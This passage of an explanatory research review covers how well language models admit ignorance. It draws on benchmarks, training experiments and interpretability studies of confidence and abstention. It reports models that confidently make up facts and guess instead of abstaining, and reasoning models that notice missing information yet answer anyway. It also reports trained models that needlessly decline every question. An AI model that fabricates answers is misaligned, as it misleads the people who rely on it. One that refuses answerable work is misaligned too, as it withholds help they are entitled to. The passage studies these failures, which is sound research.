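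In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much the same for ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. They also had the models state their confidence, and calculated how the models would have scored if a separate program had applied the threshold to those numbers. All ten would have scored better, so their stated confidence contained information that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer. They would still have scored below zero at high penalties, though, because they were too confident.

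The difference from Kalai and colleagues' result may come from the questions, since SimpleQA asks for isolated facts and the other tests mostly require reasoning. The prompt's wording may matter too. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Yet with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which increases the penalty for a wrong answer, changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

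People's answers can also depend on whether a question offers "don't know" as an option, as in the surveys about invented laws. A higher abstention rate under an open rubric therefore doesn't prove that a model is weighing its chance of being right. To show that, its abstentions would also have to change with the threshold. Moon's models had 3 to 8 billion weights, and larger ones may do better, as the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did.

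### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers argue that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable, so no scoring rule can eliminate it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives two main proofs. The first lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second question, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

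The second proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could store the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest. The table and the model together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

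Both proofs depend on what counts as a hallucination. In the halting proof, the model can output only 1 for "halts" or 0 for "doesn't halt", so it can't abstain. In the first proof, any output that differs from the defined truth is a hallucination, so "I don't know" would count too. If abstaining is allowed, a model can avoid ever being wrong about halting. It could run a program for 1,000 steps, answer "halts" if the program stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give a simpler example of a system that has a calculator and a database of facts, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models.

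Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing to answer reveals a model to be incomplete. It does, and their proofs establish that no model can answer every question correctly. But a model can be incomplete without stating falsehoods, and that is as harmless as the passer-by not knowing a birthday. A model also doesn't need great ability to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

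A model as broad as a modern chatbot will still make some errors. If it answers whenever it is more than 90% sure, and its confidence is accurate, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong. A stricter threshold reduces errors but makes the model withhold more right answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) says that if the impossibility results are correct, the practical aim should be to manage and disclose hallucinations instead of eliminating them. That aim also makes sense without the proofs, since few users would want a chatbot that answers only when it is certain.

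### Raters who dislike doubt

Another objection is that benchmarks matter less than the people who rate models' outputs. In one common form of post-training, people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong response to an accurate but hedged one, and that models therefore learn to sound knowledgeable.

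Experiments confirm that reward models are biased towards confident answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model tested favoured responses with high stated confidence. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate at recognising correct answers when those answers expressed uncertainty.

Human raters seem to prefer plain statements to hedged ones, but they may not favor expressions of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human choices used to train such models, expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), while expressions of doubt counted against a response. A model that learns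 from these choices will tend to leave out "I think" without adding "I'm certain", which fits the finding that models rarely hedge unless asked to.

This bias can make models overconfident even if no benchmark rewards guessing. Overconfidence can also arise without raters, as it did when Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers. Neither finding shows which cause has more influence on the chatbots people use, because developers combine both kinds of training. If raters matter a great deal, changing the benchmarks will not be enough, and developers will also have to correct their reward models.

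### The risk of needless abstention

Penalizing wrong answers more heavily may lead models to decline questions they could have answered, but the scoring rule discourages this. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, a model that declines a question it has an 80% chance of getting right gives up an expected 0.6 points, and a model that declines everything scores zero. Kalai and colleagues also want to test models without a penalty, where every abstention lowers the expected score.

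But a model may not respond to the rule as intended. When Moon's models had to answer, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, they answered only 7% of questions. Moon then took the models' own estimates of whether their answers were right, corrected these using known results, and applied the threshold with a separate program. This method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, and its gain in points over always abstaining was almost four times as large. It was less reliable on unfamiliar material, and sometimes did worse than always abstaining when Moon applied a correction from one set of questions to another.

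*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar problem with questions that have two possible answers. Models declined some questions when "Unknown" was an option, but got about 66% of those right when it wasn't, compared with 50% by chance. When asked why they had declined, they nearly always called the question unanswerable. Whether they should have answered depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a guess with a 66% chance of being right gains 0.32 points on average when the penalty is 1 and loses 0.36 when it is 3.

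Training can also make a model decline too often. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers, it learned to decline every puzzle. Outside tests, there is usually no stated penalty because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely specify how sure a chatbot should be before it answers. A user may welcome a guess about what an acronym means but need the model to admit when it doesn't know how much weight a lift can carry.

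## How often current models admit ignorance

A chatbot should decline a question if nobody could answer it as asked, or if the model never learned the answer. Models tested in 2025 were poor at declining both kinds. By late 2026 the best scores on hard factual questions were much higher, but some of the leading models reached those scores mainly by learning more facts, and they still guess at most questions whose answers they haven't learned.

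### Six kinds of question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions and identifies six situations in which a model should not give a direct answer. The table has an example of each, and the one about the dog comes from the paper.

| Kind | Example | A good reply would |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life on other planets? | say that nobody knows |
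| False premise | When did Einstein win a Nobel Prize for relativity? | point out that he never did |
| Stale | Who is the prime minister of Japan now? | warn that the answer may have changed since training |
| Subjective | Which is the best Beatles album? | say that it depends on taste |
| Missing context | My dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? | point out that it depends on her weight |
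| Unclear intent | What is the population of Georgia? | separate the country from the US state |

At 5 mg/kg, a 10 kg dog needs 50 mg and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg, so an answer that gives a single dose without being told the dog's weight relies on a made-up one. Kirichenko and colleagues use "abstention" for any reply that avoids a definite answer, so correcting the premise about Einstein counts even though it doesn't admit ignorance.

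The study tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, and versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights did about equally well. The models seldom abstained on questions they should have answered, so their main fault was answering when they should have abstained.

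In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model in this position has answered a question the user didn't ask. Their method has the model reconstruct the question from its written reasoning alone, then compares the result with the original. If the reasoning assumed a 10 kg dog, the reconstructed question would mention 10 kg and the user's would not, so the system would abstain. In 33 of 36 comparisons, this method was better than five others at abstaining when the model would have been wrong and answering when it would have been right.

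Gourabathina and colleagues apply their idea to five of the six kinds of question, leaving out stale ones. A model can understand a question about Japan's prime minister correctly and still name the previous one. An invented birthday would probably also go undetected, because the model would still be reasoning about the right person's birthday.

### A gap in the question or a gap in the model

Most of the six kinds are faults in the question, so they are the same for every model. The birthday that DeepSeek-V3 made up is different, because the question is clear and another model might answer it correctly. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a gap in the question "data uncertainty" and a gap in the model "model uncertainty". A model needs to tell them apart because it has to ask the user for the dog's weight but may be able to find the birthday with a search engine.

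Ren and colleagues gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. The answerable ones were hard. Some required several web searches, which the models could not make, and the others came from mathematics olympiads. The unanswerable ones included mathematics problems with a necessary condition removed. A model had to answer each question or output one of two labels, "Data Uncertain" or "Model Uncertain". If it could not solve an answerable question, the correct output was "Model Uncertain".

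The researchers scored each label with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often a label was correct when the model used it, adjusted for the unequal numbers of questions. Recall is how often the model used the label when it was needed. On the factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 for gaps in the question but 29 for gaps in its own knowledge. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 70 and 4. The two scores were closer for GPT-4o (78 and 67) and Claude Sonnet 4 (74 and 67).

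A high score for "Model Uncertain" may hide needless abstention, because using that label counts as correct even on questions the model could have solved. The scores for gaps in the question are higher than AbstentionBench would suggest, perhaps because the prompt included the labels.

### Scoring knowledge and restraint

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that measures gaps in a model's knowledge, built by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources to test facts that only an expert would know. Models cannot search the web, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

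Another model grades the answers. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

The benchmark reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions that a model gets right, and two other figures:

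net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for each wrong answer, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give for penalising errors. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, counting only the questions it failed to get right. Two invented models, each with 100 questions, show how the figures can conflict.

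| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 30 | 75% |
| Cautious | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 45 | 10% |

The bold model is more accurate, but the cautious one has the better net score. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The bold model would score higher if each wrong answer canceled less than 0.4 of a right one.

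The bold model's hallucination rate is 75% because, of the 40 questions it failed to get right, it answered 30 wrongly and abstained on 10. Only a third of the answers it gave were wrong (30 of 90).

A low hallucination rate can also be misleading, since a model that declines every question scores 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. It has only about a billion weights, and few people would choose it as a source of expert knowledge.

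### From November 2025 to November 2026

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three of 36 models had a net score above zero when the benchmark appeared in November. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8, and the other two were GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A program that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 got 39% right, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

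A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. In April 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had measured was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20.

| Date | Question set | Best net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
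|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Original | 4.8 | 39% | 26% |
| April 2026 | Original | – | 57% | 17% |
| September 2026 | Original | 44 | 67% | 1% |
| Early November 2026 | Version 1.1 | 54 | 68% | 4% |

The records in each row usually belong to different models. The last row also uses different questions, because version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It is fairer to compare 4.8 with 44, since both come from the original set.

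Even that comparison may favor the newer models. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on 2025 models and used the results to keep the set difficult, which put those models at a disadvantage. Leaked questions are less likely to explain the newer models' results. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original set, so developers could have trained on it, but when version 1.1 came out, the scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

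A net score can rise because a model knows more or because it guesses less, and the leading models differ in this, much like the bold and cautious models above. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right. Its net score of 46 means it got about 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

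On the original questions, Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48% in 2025. Fable 5.1's scores on the same set imply a rate of about 73%, so Anthropic's leading model had learned far more facts but had become less likely to abstain when it didn't know one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports the same pattern in an earlier release, Opus 5, which scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

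OpenAI's newest models also guess often. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% but did not make the top three on net score, which means that it got fewer than half of the questions right. Models of similar standing can therefore respond very differently to expert-level questions, even though all are prompted to abstain when unsure.

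The questions above are short and asked without web access. HalluHard, a benchmark from Swiss and German researchers, tests conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, each with an opening question and two follow-ups. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, searching cut the share of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but the share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. These rates may have improved since, because Opus 4.5 is well behind the models of late 2026. Even with search, a model can find a real page that doesn't contain the answer, and it then has to notice that.

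### Does reasoning make models worse at abstaining?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training them to do this can make them less likely to admit ignorance. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with the ordinary models on which they were based. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often made up details missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at abstaining.

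Training probably explains much of this. It typically rewards reasoning models for solving problems whose answers a program can check, so they get no reward for concluding that a problem has no solution. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model after each stage of post-training and found that the stage using such rewards reduced abstention.

The effect was still there in 2026, at least in smaller open models. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested six families of models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They warned each model in the prompt that information might be missing and told it to abstain if so. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions identified what was missing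 within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but then carried on.

The models also did worse than people. In a study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the 83 participants analysed recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who had seen examples of both kinds and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to raise the problem in their own replies.

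Ren and colleagues found more mixed results when they tested five sizes of Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. The table gives the F1 scores for "Model Uncertain", which measure how well each model recognised its own limits.

| Model | Facts, no reasoning | Facts, reasoning | Mathematics, no reasoning | Mathematics, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.7 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 12.7 |
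| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 | 19.0 | 23.3 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | 35.6 | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.2 | 65.0 | 52.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.2 | 40.5 | 84.8 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, reasoning lowered the score at every model size. With reasoning, the largest model solved 80% of the olympiad problems but never correctly attributed a failure to its own limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that such models learn to treat every problem as solvable, and so tend to attribute their failures to the question. On factual questions, though, reasoning helped three of the five models.

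Reasoning doesn't have to make a model worse at recognising its limits. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, scored 89.5 for "Model Uncertain" in mathematics, the highest of all 18 models. Gemini 4 Argon had its 4% hallucination rate on its highest reasoning setting. But AA-Omniscience contains no questions with missing information, and neither Tsvilodub's team nor Ren's tested the frontier models of late 2026. The 2025 finding therefore still holds for many open models, but it is uncertain whether it applies to the newest ones.

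### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model to abstain by showing it examples, but the examples have to match the gaps in that model's knowledge. R-Tuning finds those gaps by testing the model first. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method. They gave a model a set of questions, replaced the target answer with "I don't know" wherever the model had answered incorrectly, and trained the model on the result.

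Rewards are a newer alternative. Jha and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an amount r for "I don't know". As with exam penalties, this sets a threshold for p, the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering pays only if

p > (1 + r)/2

With r at 0.3, the model should answer when it is more than 65% sure. The experiments tested several values of r on two small models, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each table cell shows the percentages of questions the model got right, got wrong and declined to answer.

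| r | Answer if more than | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% sure | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% sure | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% sure | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% sure | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Before this training, when it had to answer every question, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. Training with the highest reward cut its wrong answers to 10.3%, but also cut its right answers to 48%, so nearly half of its abstentions seem to have replaced right answers.

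Much of the benefit was available without training. When the researchers only added "I don't know" to the options, the untrained Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. With 1 point added for each right answer and 1 subtracted for each wrong one, it scored 38.1 per 100 questions, slightly more than the 37.7 for the model trained with the highest reward. Training helps when errors matter more. If each wrong answer subtracts 3 points, the untrained model scores −16.5 and the trained one 17.1. The test had only around 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

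Granite ended up declining every question, which scored 0.3 points per question. It was initially right less than half of the time, so answering everything would have averaged about −0.06. It could have scored higher by declining only the doubtful questions, but it would have had to identify them. The reward gave Qwen less incentive to decline everything, because answering everything would have averaged 0.35. A reward that suits one model can therefore make another useless, as happened when Mohamadi and colleagues' small model learned to decline every logic puzzle.

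Rewards can also leave a model abstaining too little. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never output "I don't know" before training, so it rarely earned the reward for doing so and did not learn to abstain. Jha and colleagues got around this by training it on examples first. Granite did better when they assigned "I don't know" to a random 30% of the examples than when they assigned it to the questions Granite had got wrong. They think this is because "I don't know" made up about 60% of the answers in the second case, and the model never recovered from seeing so many.

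Researchers can find out how many of a model's abstentions are needless by making it answer anyway. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it gave nearly ten additional wrong answers for every additional right one, so few of its abstentions had been needless. A model can evidently decline most questions while rarely declining ones it would have answered correctly.

Training on questions with missing information has done less harm to models' ability to answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded correct outcomes and penalised any reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether something was missing. In models with 4 and 8 billion weights, abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. Ren and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on rewritten mathematics problems, and the models became better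 at attributing their uncertainty on factual questions too, without losing accuracy. Such problems are easier for developers to use because removing a condition makes a problem unanswerable for every model, whereas developers have to test whether a particular model can correctly give someone's birthday.

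## Whether a model consults its own uncertainty

A model could learn to decline questions that look hard without estimating whether it can answer them. If it usually gets questions about obscure chemists wrong, declining all of them will prevent many errors, even though it may know some of the answers. A person could do the same by saying "I don't know" to anything about chemistry. To find out whether a model consults its own uncertainty, researchers have to distinguish refusals caused by an internal estimate of its chance of being right from those caused by the topic or form of the question.

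### What the question gives away

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the question alone predicts a model's failures. They trained one classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, using the model's internal activity just before it answered. A second classifier made the same prediction using only a numerical summary of the question from sBERT, a program whose roughly 23 million weights are too few to store many facts.

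On one set of factual questions, the classifier that used Llama's activity had an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier that used only the questions reached 0.83. Most of the performance that looked like self-knowledge was therefore possible without access to Llama's activity, given its results on similar questions.

Questions give such clues for ordinary reasons. Llama did much better on some topics than on others. A guess on a yes/no question has an even chance of being right. Some answer keys also left out correct answers, such as those that listed only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field. A classifier could therefore learn to expect "errors" on questions with several right answers.

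When the researchers tested both classifiers on topics missing from their training, the AUROC fell to 0.70 with Llama's activity and 0.58 without it. The gap widened from 0.06 to 0.13, so Llama's activity seems to contain information about what Llama knows. The gap is only a rough measure of that information, because Llama may also represent the question in more detail than sBERT does.

### Confidence first, abstention second

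*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested in four phases whether abstention depends on confidence. It used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. Each model received 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options that always included the right answer. One question asked who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and the options included the chemist Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

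In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice. GPT-4o's probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided its scores by 4.1, a number fitted on 1,000 other questions, before converting them to probabilities. The models could not abstain yet, so the option of abstaining could not have influenced these measurements.

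The second phase repeated the questions and added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, more often when its earlier confidence had been low. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other possible causes: the question's difficulty (how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs with the options reordered), how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and ten numbers summarising the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as any of the others.

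The check on topic and wording was weaker than the one Seo and colleagues used. The ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in a fuller numerical description of the questions, so they could have missed some clues. But another result suggests that a question's topic and wording explain little of Gemma's confidence. The researchers could predict that confidence fairly well from Gemma's internal activity just before it answered, but hardly at all from its activity at the end of the question, before it had processed the options.

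### Why abstaining barely improved accuracy

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it declined more than half of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, a small gain for so many abstentions. The table gives these results as numbers of questions and compares them with those of a model that abstains at random.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those answered |
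|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had to answer | 637 | 363 | 0 | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o could abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 | 69.1% |
| Abstaining at random | 276 | 158 | 566 | 63.7% |

By abstaining, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. Abstaining equally often at random would have removed about 205 wrong answers and 361 right ones, so GPT-4o was only slightly better than random at avoiding errors.

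One reason is that GPT-4o followed its confidence only loosely. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence, but it shifted gradually from mostly abstaining to mostly answering, so it often declined questions when its confidence was high and answered others when it was low. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence. If that figure held for these questions, declining the 566 with the lowest confidence would have left at least about 80% of the remaining original answers correct. GPT-4o's confidence therefore contained much more information than GPT-4o used in deciding when to abstain.

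The prompt is another likely reason, because it may have made GPT-4o too cautious. Every question had a right answer, but the prompt warned that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and told the model to choose the fifth option if it saw no clearly correct answer, adding that it was better to be safe than sorry.

The multiple-choice format also makes the abstentions harder to interpret, because the fifth option could mean "none of these" instead of "I don't know". If GPT-4o had learned a wrong name for the award winner that wasn't among the options, choosing the fifth option would be a confident mistake. Its confidence in the four listed names would still be low, so we can't use a link between low confidence and abstention to distinguish such mistakes from admissions of ignorance.

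### Changing confidence from the inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other, so in the third phase the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them it had strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and on the other 25 it had favoured an answer less strongly or had nearly abstained. The researchers could then add or subtract the difference in average activity between the two groups while Gemma processed 500 other questions.

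Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions when left unchanged. Adding the high-confidence pattern at full strength lowered the rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift in probability between abstaining and the four answers. Another quarter came from a change in how often Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

This shows that the pattern affects abstention, but it is less certain that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how likely Gemma was to abstain, so the pattern may include a tendency just to output the number 5. Gemma also always output its most probable option, so moving enough probability away from 5 was bound to reduce abstention. A pattern taken from the first phase, which had no fifth option, would have been a cleaner test. Kumaran and colleagues used the second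 phase because they wanted to derive the pattern in the same setting where they would apply it.

The results on stated confidence are harder to explain as a tendency to output 5. In a separate prompt without an abstention option, each model saw its answer and rated its confidence in it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the probabilities of the four answers at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. The models' abstentions therefore seem to depend on more than the probabilities.

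Acting on confidence doesn't help much if that confidence poorly predicts whether an answer is correct. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62. When the researchers raised its abstention rate from 7.0% to 66.5%, accuracy on the remaining questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. In the terms psychologists use for people, Gemma had some control over its answers, but its monitoring was weak.

### Following an instructed threshold

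In the fourth phase, the prompt instructed the models to choose an answer, silently rate the chance that it was right, and output the answer only if that chance exceeded a given threshold. Otherwise they were to output 5, which now meant asking a better-informed model for advice. The prompt no longer suggested that a question might have no right answer, so abstaining was closer to admitting ignorance.

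GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose from 0% to 100%. Its confidence from the first phase still mattered, and had about as much influence as the threshold. But it did not follow the instruction exactly. According to the researchers' fitted model, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction, and whose confidence was accurate, would switch when the threshold equalled its confidence. At 80% confidence, it would answer under any threshold below 80%, whereas GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%.

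Given the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. This selection made it likely that the threshold would affect abstention. Gemma's confidence also affected abstention, which the selection did not guarantee. Like Moon's experiments with stated scoring rules, this shows how much a model's abstention can depend on wording.

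All four phases used short factual questions, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The results therefore may not apply to models that write out a long chain of reasoning, which can become more or less confident as they reason.

### Familiar names and a default reply

Researchers have also looked for the internal steps that lead a model to say "I don't know". As described earlier, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, unless a familiar name switches off that response. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found a related mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once.

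Researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. One pattern of activity inside the model appeared for known names such as *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another appeared for invented ones such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Because the invented names look much like the real ones, the difference must depend on what the model has learned rather than on a general clue such as the topic.

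To test whether the patterns affect when a model declines to answer, Ferrando and colleagues gave 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model decline almost all of them, and removing the pattern made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" pattern led it to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

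The researchers found both patterns in the base model, so post-training seems to have linked "I don't know" to an existing signal. The "unknown" pattern also weakened the later steps that retrieve facts about a name, so it affects recall as well as the decision to answer.

A model can recognise a name without having the right facts. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

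Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about the answer itself, and found a pattern that was stronger just before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 in an earlier Gemma model. In ordinary text, the pattern was active on statements that something was undisclosed or undecided, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. This is closer to an estimate of whether the model can answer, but the evidence for that role is correlational.

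### Why a signal of ignorance may not change the answer

A model can have an internal signal to abstain that is too weak to stop it from answering. Nguyen and colleagues traced the answering and abstaining scores described earlier to particular parts of ten models. The parts that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result.

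Amplifying the parts that favour abstaining reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they leaned towards declining from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate classifier that used the activity of the relevant parts wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. It was right about 81% of the time overall, compared with 69% for the models' own scores. The models' activity therefore contained information that their outputs did not reflect.

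A model's "I don't know" may also be partly stylistic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke down the internal direction associated with declining to answer and found patterns for hedging, official-sounding deference, politeness and apology. Only one pattern, which produces the opening word of the refusal, accounted for the direction's causal effect on refusal. The researchers found no corresponding pattern that marked an answer as made up.

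### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

Training can improve a model's estimate of its own accuracy, but the estimate may rest on different information for different questions. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers tested the models on topics excluded from training.

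Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The researchers got the first figure by asking the models for a number and the second by reading the estimate from the models' internal activity. After training, each model could predict its accuracy but could no longer answer questions, so the researchers compared its predictions with the original version's answers.

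They then compared the trained estimates with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. Output consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were on one option, whether right or wrong:

output consistency = 1 − H / log(number of options)

H is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Three imaginary cases show how accuracy and consistency can differ.

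| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
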